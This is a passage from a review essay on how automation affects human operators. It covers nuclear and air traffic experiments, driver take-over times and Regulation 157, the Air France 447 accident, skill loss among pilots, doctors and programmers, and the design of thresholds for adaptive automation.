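Their second objection was to how awareness was measured. After each run, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and were scored on how closely they agreed with experts. But the hypothesis concerns whether operators know the state of the plant, such as whether a valve is open or closed, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing what it is.

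Wickens and colleagues had three further complaints. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, a statistically reliable result that the experimenters had discounted.

The experimenters addressed the concern that they had tested too few crews by adding equivalent data from two more scenarios. By their calculation, this raised the chance of detecting an effect to 94%, but they still found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). The added data make it less likely that they missed a large effect, but still don't include a measure of routine work.

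### What counts as a failure

By 2024 the debate had shifted to what counts as an automation failure. The two experimenters pointed out that most laboratory studies use one kind, in which an aid suddenly stops or gives a wrong answer for no reason the person could discover. In real accidents, the automation often works as designed but with false sensor data, in conditions its designers never planned for, or in a mode the operator doesn't know is active. The stuck valve case partly resembled these accidents. The procedure system could not go on to its next step until the valve closed, so for the crew the automation had stopped working too.

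Fifteen commentaries followed. One critic, who otherwise sided with Wickens and colleagues, accepted that the stuck valve was representative of many real automation failures but raised three other doubts. After the first run, another stuck valve would hardly have surprised the crews. Ratings made at the end of a run might reflect what the crew had worked out by then, too late to help. And working through a checklist with nothing else to do is the kind of task least likely to leave people out of the loop.

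The experimenters replied that the crews had plenty else to do, and that even after several runs some crews had not thought of using the block valve or were slow to use it. They were right that the task had not become trivial. Their defence of the awareness measure is weaker. They argued that experienced operators keep a running memory of events and can report it afterwards. That may be true, but a rating of importance doesn't show what an operator knew when the valve stuck.

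The same critic argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few experiments in which it doesn't appear are weak evidence against it. The critic also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. By the critic's count, 58% involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These cases show that trained professionals have this problem outside the laboratory, but they can't show that it grows with the degree of automation, because the list leaves out the flights on which the crew recovered or automation prevented an accident.

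Another commentator wanted to give the operators' own reports more weight, since experts often know when they are close to the limit of what they can manage, even if their results haven't yet suffered. The experimenters thought the reports might only reflect unfamiliarity with a new system. The same commentator recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure the evidence that there is no effect, whereas a conventional test can only fail to find one. This would have suited the dispute because one side's main finding was the absence of an effect.

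Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment is reasonable evidence that automating a procedure need not make licensed crews worse at handling a plant fault. Wickens and colleagues expect the harm when the procedure system gives wrong instructions, and nobody in the exchange produced a comparable test of licensed crews in that situation.

### Two aids at once

If a highly automated system leaves people unprepared, a designer might keep a simpler aid running beside it. An experiment published in 2025 tested this idea on 192 people, who had to keep aircraft safely apart in an air traffic control simulation.

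The simpler aid highlighted pairs of aircraft that were in conflict or would narrowly miss each other, but the participant had to resolve the conflicts. The more automated aid resolved the conflicts itself. Each participant had one or both aids and experienced one automation failure. The table compares how often participants missed the failure, using the group with only the more automated aid as the baseline.

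| Aids provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting kept working, people who had both aids also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than the baseline group. The highlighted pair was still on the screen, so they could see that nothing had dealt with it.

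The last row doesn't fit the simple lumberjack pattern, because people with the less automated system were by far the most likely to miss its failure. The researchers think participants relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look, so they paid little attention to an unmarked conflict. The proposed line between diagnosis and action wouldn't have predicted this, because highlighting falls on the diagnosis side, which was supposed to be safer.

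The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. In the meta-analysis, recovery meant doing a task by hand after the automation had broken down completely. In the air traffic experiment, people first had to notice that something was wrong. An aid that only directs attention may leave a person's decision-making skills intact and still do serious harm when it fails, because the person doesn't notice the problem and so never makes a decision about it.

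Whether to provide both aids depends on how often they fail together. Let q be the share of the resolving aid's failures in which the highlighting fails as well. Compared with the resolving aid alone, providing both changes the miss rate by

−8 × (1 − q) + 15 × q percentage points

which is zero when q is about 0.35. Below that, adding the highlighting helps. Two aids with separate sensors and separate software should be well below it. If both depend on the same radar track, they may nearly always fail together, and the second aid then makes matters worse. The same would go for the hospital monitor with the misplaced pressure sensor, where one false reading produces both the alert and the dose.

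These figures come from one task and one failure per person, so the 0.35 is a rough guide at best. Giving each person only one failure also has an advantage, because people who experience several in one session learn to expect them.

### What students can show about operators

Licensed operators are scarce and expensive, so there were only eight nuclear crews, and laboratory experiments usually recruit students. The NRC has studied how far students can stand in for operators. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes how the agency and the University of Central Florida simplified a control-room simulator until students could run it after some training.

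They gave the students only tasks that depend on rules or physical skill: checking that an instrument shows the right state, watching a reading for a change, and moving a control as instructed. They excluded tasks that depend on knowledge of the plant, such as working out what has gone wrong when no procedure fits, because students lack that knowledge.

Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, compared 71 students with 18 expert operators on the same touchscreen simulator, and with another 30 operators on an older style of control panel. On the touchscreen, students and operators gave similar workload ratings, with about 60% of the ratings in each group low, and their brain activity and heart-rate variability did not differ significantly. Operators reported high workload more often on the older panel (12 of 30) than on the touchscreen (1 of 18).

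On this evidence, the equipment and the task affected workload more than expertise did. The effects of equipment and task can't be separated, because the operators on the older panel also followed a longer emergency procedure, with 69 steps compared with 12. A sample of 18 could also easily hide a moderate difference between operators and students. The operators' ratings were somewhat lower on average, and they reported significantly less of some kinds of visual and spatial demand.

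A later reanalysis by the NRC found that students and operators both rated their workload lower than physiological measures indicated, which is another reason to treat self-ratings with caution. Both groups also needed repeated attempts to carry out some of the required actions. If students keep missing a touchscreen button, operators probably have trouble with it too, so testing with students is an inexpensive way to find such problems.

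*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2025) compared levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale with 45 students following an emergency procedure. At level 5 the operator approves each step, and at level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto it. Not all of the students' results supported the idea that more automation means less work.

Responses were faster on some tasks at the higher level of automation, but the students' rating of time pressure rose from 19 to 28 out of 100. Their overall workload rating did not change significantly, going from 22 to 25. The students may have felt more hurried when the computer did more because they had to keep up with the deadline for objecting to its proposed steps. On this point, their results are probably informative about operators too, because anyone has to read a proposed step before the time runs out.

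Students are a much poorer guide to how operators recover from a serious failure. An experienced operator knows the plant better and may recognize a wrong recommendation that a student would accept. But the operator may also have watched the system work correctly for years, and so have less reason to check it than a student who first used it an hour ago. Because these differences have opposite effects, researchers can't correct students' results by assuming that experts do better. Watkins and colleagues say that their findings on trust and reliance may not carry over to operators, and that a single session shows only how trust begins. Their students reported only moderate trust in a system that was right about 90% of the time, and an operator who had just spent an uneventful year in a control room would probably trust it more.

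## Taking over when the automation stops or fails

An operator may have only seconds to take over from a system after watching it run without incident for a year. To do that well, the operator needs enough time, an up-to-date picture of the situation and skills that haven't faded. Which of these the operator lacks first depends on the job. The psychologist Ben Morrison points out in Downes's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (2025) that a pilot may have several minutes to find and deal with a problem, while a driver has to respond within seconds.

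### From the alert to stable control

In a level 3 car on a motorway, for example, the driver may be reading, which level 3 allows. Roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings that the system relies on, so the car sounds an alert. The driver hears it, looks up, works out what is wrong and decides whether to brake or steer. Meanwhile, the driver's hands and feet move to the controls. The driver then starts to brake or steer, and afterwards still has to settle the car into its lane at a safe speed.

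Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, describe roughly this sequence. Researchers can time the driver's response to any of several points in it: when the gaze first moves, when the eyes reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel, or when the driver intervenes. Take-over time usually runs from the alert, or from the event itself if there is no alert, until the driver intervenes. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, end it at the driver's first conscious input, which experimenters generally identify by the wheel turning more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moving more than 10% of its travel.

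Two studies cited by Liang and colleagues found that drivers took about the same time to get their hands and feet ready in every scenario. Most of the variation in takeover time therefore probably comes from understanding the situation and choosing a response, which a driver who is already holding the wheel may not have done yet.

Take-over time also doesn't measure what the driver does after the first input. A driver who swerves without looking after 1.5 seconds scores better than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes smoothly after four. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note this limitation of their own meta-analysis, which measured how soon people took over but not how well.

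### How long drivers take

That meta-analysis covered 129 studies published up to 2018, with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average take-over times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and so no reason to hurry, so these times don't always show how quickly people could have taken over.

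Comparisons within the same experiment show what speeds people up or slows them down:

| Change | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task | 0.29 s slower |
| An alert, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second take-over, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
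| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert alone* | 1.41 s faster |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone delays a driver's takeover much more than watching a video on a fixed screen, presumably because the driver has to put the phone down first. Many of the averages look too good because people do better on a second attempt. Experimenters often have each person take over several times, whereas a driver on the road may be doing it for the first time in months.

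Average take-over times also don't show which drivers are most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of take-over times. Conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread between drivers (r = 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver tends to slow the slowest drivers even more.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles from 2010 to 2025 and found no agreed take-over time for all situations. From 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, they calculated an average take-over time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. These drivers were presumably trained staff who were watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly an owner who has been reading would take over. The effect of age is also unsettled. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and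 younger ones 3.61, but another found no significant difference.

### Ten seconds at motorway speed

Regulators still have to choose how long a driver gets to take over. UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane keeping systems, which Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describes as performing the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads. Under the version in force since January 2023, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the car must warn the driver when it needs them to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it may not begin to do so until at least 10 seconds after the warning started. If there is a severe fault, it may begin stopping at once.

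According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the same set of amendments raised the top speed for these systems to 130 km/h, which is 36.1 metres a second. Multiplying speed by time gives the distance the car covers while the driver is still taking over:

| Time | Whose time it is | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s | Average in the manufacturers' cases | 41 m |
| 2.72 s | Average in the meta-analysis | 98 m |
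| 8.0 s | A slow older driver who had been reading | 289 m |
| 10 s | Minimum under Regulation 157 | 361 m |

The 8.0 seconds is two standard deviations above the average of 4.33 seconds. The situation in that experiment was not urgent, so the same driver might be quicker in a real emergency.

Suppose a stationary lorry is exactly 10 seconds ahead when the warning starts, and the car holds its speed until the driver brakes. A hard stop on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, then takes another 82 metres. The average driver stops after 180 metres, with half the distance to spare. The slow driver needs 371 metres and hits the lorry. Regulation 157 is meant to prevent this by requiring the car to keep driving during the warning and stay able to brake for obstacles. In many experiments, however, the automation switches off when the warning time runs out.

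Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, listed failed transfers of control among the problems designers still had to solve. A car that can stop itself partly solves this, but a car stopped on a motorway is also a hazard.

UNECE also requires the car's own displays to switch off as soon as the warning starts, if the driver has been using them for something other than driving. This removes one distraction but not a handheld phone, which the meta-analysis suggests is the bigger problem.

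### Drivers who are supposed to be watching

Partial automation, or level 2, requires the driver to supervise the road throughout, and the car may give no warning before it makes a mistake. UNECE has separate rules for these driver assistance systems. In the meta-analysis, drivers at level 2 took over after 2.14 seconds on average, compared with 2.80 seconds at higher levels, as one would expect if they were already watching the road. This does not show how closely drivers watch the road outside experiments about taking over.

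Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 articles, with 1,482 participants, that compared level 2 (partially automated) driving with manual driving. On their effect-size measure, which works like Cohen's d, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. They found practically no difference in workload (0.04), but drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more (0.51). They found no sign that unpublished results had inflated this second figure, and it didn't differ significantly between real cars and simulators.

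The evidence that drivers do more side tasks, such as texting, under partial automation is weaker. The overall difference was 0.28, but almost all of it came from three simulator samples, where the difference was 0.76. In the seven samples from real roads, it was 0.11 and not statistically significant. An experimenter was in the car in nearly all the road studies, which may have discouraged drivers from using their phones.

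Supervising therefore seems to be about as demanding as driving, though it leaves people freer to look elsewhere. Earlier research had found a large drop in effort, but with systems that did more of the driving. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, reported average workload ratings of 43.5% for manual driving and 22.7% for highly automated driving, in which the driver no longer had to watch the road. They also found that automation could improve drivers' awareness of their surroundings if the drivers had a reason to look for things, but worsened it if they did something else.

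Vasta and Biondi didn't measure take-overs, but we can estimate how much looking away could delay one. A car at 130 km/h travels 72 metres during a two-second glance at a screen. If the hazard appears at the start of that glance and no alert sounds, the glance adds two seconds to the time the driver needs to respond.

Drivers may not realise that this is happening. Downes reports that George Nasser and colleagues at Macquarie University had people drive about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those with automation rated their awareness of the situation higher but travelled further before reacting, both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. If that holds on real roads, asking drivers whether they feel ready to take over is a poor way to check that they are.

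Nasser's example of the worst case is a fatal crash in the United States in 2016. A Tesla's partial automation system, Autopilot, had been active for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands had been on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The system did not detect a truck crossing the road, and the driver did not intervene.

### Air France 447

More time might not have saved that driver, who may not have known there was anything to respond to. The crew of Air France flight 447 knew at once that something had gone wrong and had minutes to deal with it. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published its final report in 2012.

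On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The aircraft's speed readings no longer agreed, so its computers disconnected the autopilot and then the automatic thrust. They also switched the flight controls to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, the condition in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

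The co-pilots heard the disconnection alarm and saw the speed on one display drop from about 275 knots to 60. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but no message made this clear to the crew. One co-pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. The other said they had lost the speed readings, and soon afterwards told him to go back down. The first co-pilot reduced the climb but kept the nose too high, and the aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet while losing speed.

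An aircraft in level cruise will generally keep flying if the pilot holds the nose angle and engine power about where they were, so the crew could have done that and worked through the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The ice blocked the probes for only about a minute. But 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full power and kept pulling back, although he needed to lower the nose to recover. The aircraft stalled and began to fall.

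The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. The stall warning had also become misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data on the angle of the airflow as invalid, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose could make the data valid again and restart the warning, so the right action appeared to make things worse. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

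The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they had stalled. It also found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. One accident can't show how much each gap in training contributed, and other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice in cruise and landed safely. This crew noticed the failure immediately, but their actions in the first minute turned a brief instrument fault into a stall. The case is a clear exception to the idea that people fail to take over because they notice too late.

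### Can an operator's state predict a poor recovery?

It would help to know in advance when someone is in no condition to take over. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested whether people's own ratings could predict this. They had 204 students manage simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. The automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself for half the students, while for the other half it highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths and left the student to decide what to do. In both groups, it correctly handled 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the other six, which the student had to catch.

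Every three minutes the simulation paused, and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers compared each person's last two ratings before a failure with that person's usual level, and each person's usual level with everyone else's.

Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, though they didn't leave significantly more of them unresolved. Across both groups, when a student's workload was one point above their own average, their odds of resolving the next missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Someone who normally resolves 80% of these conflicts would then resolve about 70%. A one-point rise in fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.40, and a one-point rise in trust raised them by a factor of 1.36.

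The finding on trust looks odd, since too much trust is supposed to make people careless. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students trusted the system more once they had learned which conflicts it would miss. People can learn this from a system that fails on every fifth conflict, but an operator whose system has failed once in five years has had no chance to learn when it fails.

By contrast, an earlier experiment by the same researchers, using the more automated system, found that rising trust made people slower, extra fatigue made some people faster, and workload had no effect. The new study repeated that condition with the same number of students and reproduced none of these results. In the combined groups, the researchers tested 16 direct relationships between the four states and performance. About one should look reliable by chance, and four did. Some of these relationships are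 probably real, and it makes sense that high workload and fatigue would harm performance. But a designer can't yet use such ratings to decide whether a particular person is ready to take over.

### What happens to skill

Third, an operator needs skill, which Bainbridge expected to fade without use. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios with varying amounts of automation, and the researchers asked what they were thinking about as they flew.

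The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

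This modifies Bainbridge's picture of the former expert who controls a plant like a beginner. Manual skills seem to last better than she feared, and the main weakness is in keeping track of what is going on, which the crew of flight 447 also failed to do. But the experiment had only 16 pilots and no measurement from before they began using automation, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost.

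During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced such software and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

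That is a fall of about a fifth in a measure that matters to patients. But nobody assigned the doctors or the examinations at random, and the review points out that an existing trend, the season or a different mix of patients could also explain the drop. The mix of patients is a particular concern because, once a clinic has the software, the examinations still done without it may be unusual.

A Norwegian trial avoided some of these problems. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

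| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the researchers took the AI away. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had it, but didn't clearly keep the gain. Most of the increase that remained afterwards disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that last phase.

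The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian result is compatible with anything from a modest improvement to a fall from 28% to about 23%, so it doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, and people who never relied on a tool lose little when it is removed. The Polish doctors were still switching between aided and unaided examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. If so, it would be more like a habit of waiting for the marker to appear than a loss of skill, though it would still harm patients when the software is off.

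The doctors in both studies already knew how to do the job. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation might never learn it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz on the library without help.

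Programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and those who had worked alone scored 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding and fixing errors, a skill people need when they check or take over an AI's code. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. Those who worked alone had run into more errors, and fixing them probably helped them learn.

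Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the programmers used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding tended to score below 40%, while those who asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions tended to score 65% or more. But the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may already have been keener to learn. The programmers also took the quiz right after a single session, so the results can't show whether the gap would persist over months of work.

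### What might help

Earlier warnings give drivers more time to take over, and they help up to a point. Liang and colleagues list 11 studies that recommend a warning of between 5 and 15 seconds. Eight of them recommended the longest warning they tested, or a longer one, so they show that more time helped but not where the benefit ends. Another study tested warnings from 3 to 60 seconds and recommended 10. Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it.

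Because drivers differ so much in how long they take to resume control, Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. In the studies they list, the recommended warning time exceeded the average take-over time by about 6 seconds. An adaptive warning could give a driver who is reading more time than one who is already watching the road, but the car has to predict the time needed before the driver has done anything. An automated system also can't give early warning of a failure it doesn't predict, and the autopilot on flight 447 gave no early warning.

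Attention monitoring could supply part of that prediction. Liang and colleagues rate a driver's gaze, tracked by a camera, as a strong predictor of a delayed response, although the camera can fail in poor light or when its view is obstructed. They consider heart-rate sensors and similar devices less dependable. A camera can show that a driver is looking at a phone, which is a good reason to sound an alert, but not whether a driver who is looking at the road has understood the situation. The air traffic results suggest that measures of a person's inner state are not ready to show this either.

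The evidence for making failures visible is stronger. In the meta-analysis, an alert cut take-over times by more than half a second, and sound or vibration worked better than a light alone. In the air traffic experiment with two aids, people noticed a failure sooner when a second display still marked the conflict. Flight 447 shows the limit of an alarm that indicates only that the automation has stopped. A message that the airspeed readings disagreed, followed by the nose angle and power to hold, would have given the crew the information they lacked. After reviewing research on driving, Nasser and colleagues likewise recommend displays that continuously show what the system is doing and where its limits are.

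The usual advice for maintaining manual skill is regular practice. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that hand-flying with every display working would exercise a skill pilots had mostly kept, while navigating without the map or spotting a faulty instrument would be closer to what they had lost. By the same reasoning, doctors would do some colonoscopies without AI, but those in the Polish study were already doing so when their detection rate fell. Planned returns to manual control are one way to build practice into the working day. None of these studies compared people who practised regularly with people who didn't, so we don't know how much practice is enough.

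Simulators let people practise failures that would be too dangerous to cause on purpose. In the meta-analysis, even one earlier attempt made drivers a second faster, though part of that gain may come from expecting another take-over. Expectation strongly affects pilots too. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that appear in their regular training, including a stall. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came as a surprise. They had learned what to do once they knew they were in a stall, but had little practice in recognising one. Training that varies when and how a failure appears would give them that practice, though the airline would have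 a less uniform test to mark.

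## Changing the division of control during the work

Airline pilots usually control both direction and altitude at take-off. They may hand altitude to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the landing. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) uses this example to show the weakness of deciding who does each task without also deciding when. If the division were fixed for the whole flight, a designer could automate direction, altitude, both or neither, and none of these options would be practical. Any level of automation fixed at the design stage has the same weakness.

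With adaptable automation, the operator chooses when to change the division of control during the work, while with adaptive automation the system changes it automatically. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pilot whose workload becomes too high. An adaptive system detects this and takes over some of the work, while an adaptable one does so only when the pilot asks. Both kinds transfer a whole task for a while, unlike a rule that passes single difficult cases to a person.

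The case for letting the system decide comes from William Rouse, whose research group developed the idea in the 1970s. Inagaki quotes his argument that people who most need help have little attention to spare for arranging it, and that anyone with time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without one. However, the system may switch control at a bad moment, and operators have to keep track of which tasks are theirs and which are the system's.

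### What triggers a switch

An adaptive system repeatedly measures something, compares the result with a threshold, switches a task between the operator and the machine if the result has crossed the threshold, and notifies the operator. Inagaki groups the possible triggers for a switch into critical events, measurements of the operator and predictions from a model.

At the formaldehyde plant, a loss of nitrogen could be a critical event that makes the computer take over the methanol pump. This kind of trigger is fairly easy to build because the computer only has to detect the event. But the same event may overload one operator and barely trouble another.

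Measurements such as heart rate, pupil size or the number of errors can reflect an individual operator's state. Inagaki notes that some people dislike constant monitoring, that sensors can react to brief fluctuations, and that a drop in performance appears only after the person needed help. A measurement is also useful as a trigger for changing the division of control only if it predicts how well the person will perform, and Griffiths and colleagues note that few studies have examined this for people taking over from automation.

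An automated system can use a model to estimate workload from the tasks in progress and act before the operator is overloaded, provided the model is accurate. It can also get early warning by monitoring a less important task. If the operator starts to neglect that task, the main task may soon suffer too.

Researchers have proposed many more adaptive automation systems than they have tried out. Vogl and colleagues screened a decade of aviation research and retrieved 133 articles, but only 13 applied adaptive automation. Most of the rest were reviews, design specifications or discussions of what such a system might do.

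### Why one threshold is not enough

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the operator's workload within a proper range, so the system also has to return work to the operator when workload is low. It therefore needs one threshold for switching the automation on and a lower one for switching it off.

In this invented example, a computer at the plant estimates the operator's workload once a minute, on a scale from 0 to 100, and uses the estimate to decide who controls the tank pressure in the next minute. Controlling the pressure by hand adds 15 points to the workload. The second column shows what the workload would be if the operator did everything.

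| Minute | All by hand | One threshold: on above 70, off below 70 | Two thresholds: on above 70, off below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65, manual | 65, manual |
| 2 | 75 | 75, manual | 75, manual |
| 3 | 75 | 60, automatic | 60, automatic |
| 4 | 75 | 75, manual | 60, automatic |
| 5 | 75 | 60, automatic | 60, automatic |
| 6 | 68 | 68, manual | 53, automatic |
| 7 | 62 | 62, manual | 47, automatic |
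| 8 | 62 | 62, manual | 62, manual |

With one threshold, the automation lowers the workload to 60, below the level at which the operator is judged to need help. The computer then returns control of the pressure to the operator, the workload rises to 75 again, and the cycle repeats. If the plant stayed this busy for an hour, control would switch between the operator and the computer every minute. With two thresholds, a workload of 60 is still above the lower one, so the automation stays on until the plant is less busy.

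To prevent this kind of flipping, the thresholds have to be far enough apart:

upper threshold − lower threshold > workload that the automation removes

Here the gap is 20 points and the automation removes 15, which leaves 5 points for errors in the estimate. If the errors are larger than that, the designer can widen the gap or make each mode last a minimum time. Either change keeps the operator away from the task longer than necessary. In minute 6, for instance, the operator could have managed the pressure by hand with a workload of 68, but it was still automated.

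At the level of demand in minute 6, the automation stays on if it was already on and stays off if it was already off. Operators therefore can't work out who controls the valve from how busy the plant is, so the system has to tell them about each switch.

### Giving the task back for ten minutes

A task can also be returned to the operator for reasons other than workload. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) describes an experiment in which people in a flight simulation did a tracking task and managed fuel while monitoring automation that handled the engines, over three 30-minute sessions. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and then the automation resumed. In another group, only people who had monitored poorly took over the task for those ten minutes.

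Parasuraman and colleagues found that both methods improved monitoring of the automation, which supports their use as a remedy for the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. The fixed schedule is especially attractive because it needs no sensors. But the experiment lasted only an hour and a half, so it can't show how often someone who supervises a reliable plant for months would need to take manual control, or whether ten minutes is enough to maintain skill as well as attention.

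Kaber and Endsley (2004) studied alternating periods of automation in a laboratory control task. According to Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025), the amount of work completed depended mainly on the level of automation, but adaptive periods improved performance on a secondary monitoring task. This suggests that varying the division of work over time helps people monitor a second task, but the designer still has to choose a suitable level of automation for the main one.

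### Who should start the change

Early laboratory experiments, which Inagaki summarises, had conflicting results. In a 1991 experiment, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves whether to automate a tracking task. In a 1994 one, leaving the decision to people was less beneficial when workload could rise abruptly. In a 1993 experiment, tired people were less likely to turn the automation on, even when they were supposed to. These results fit Rouse's argument fairly well, since people's own choices worked worst when they were tired or had no time to prepare.

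Sauer and colleagues compared adaptive and adaptable automation under different levels of stress in experiments published in 2012 and 2013. Johnson reports that under high stress, people who controlled the automation themselves used more active strategies and felt more confident. People sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety when the system changed the automation in response to poor performance than when an event triggered the change or they made it themselves. In a low-stress setting, no mode had a clear advantage on the main task. The trigger seems to have affected how people worked and felt more than how well they performed.

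Johnson suggests operators worry that the system will take over when they falter. That would explain why a performance trigger caused no such trouble in the study by Parasuraman and colleagues, where the system gave people more to do when they monitored poorly. But a trigger that takes work away can still help. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment where people controlled an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle. When they became worse at detecting changes, the system automated part of their work, and their attention was better than without adaptive automation. This shows that the automation helped, but a different trigger might have worked just as well.

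### Johnson's meta-analysis

Johnson pooled 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025 that compared adaptive automation with either manual work or a fixed level of automation. Positive values favour adaptive automation:

| Outcome | Average effect (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | about 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | about 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
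| Workload | about 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.35 means the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 64% of people without it. The safety result is based mostly on indirect measures, such as situation awareness scores and responses to simulated failures, rather than on accidents.

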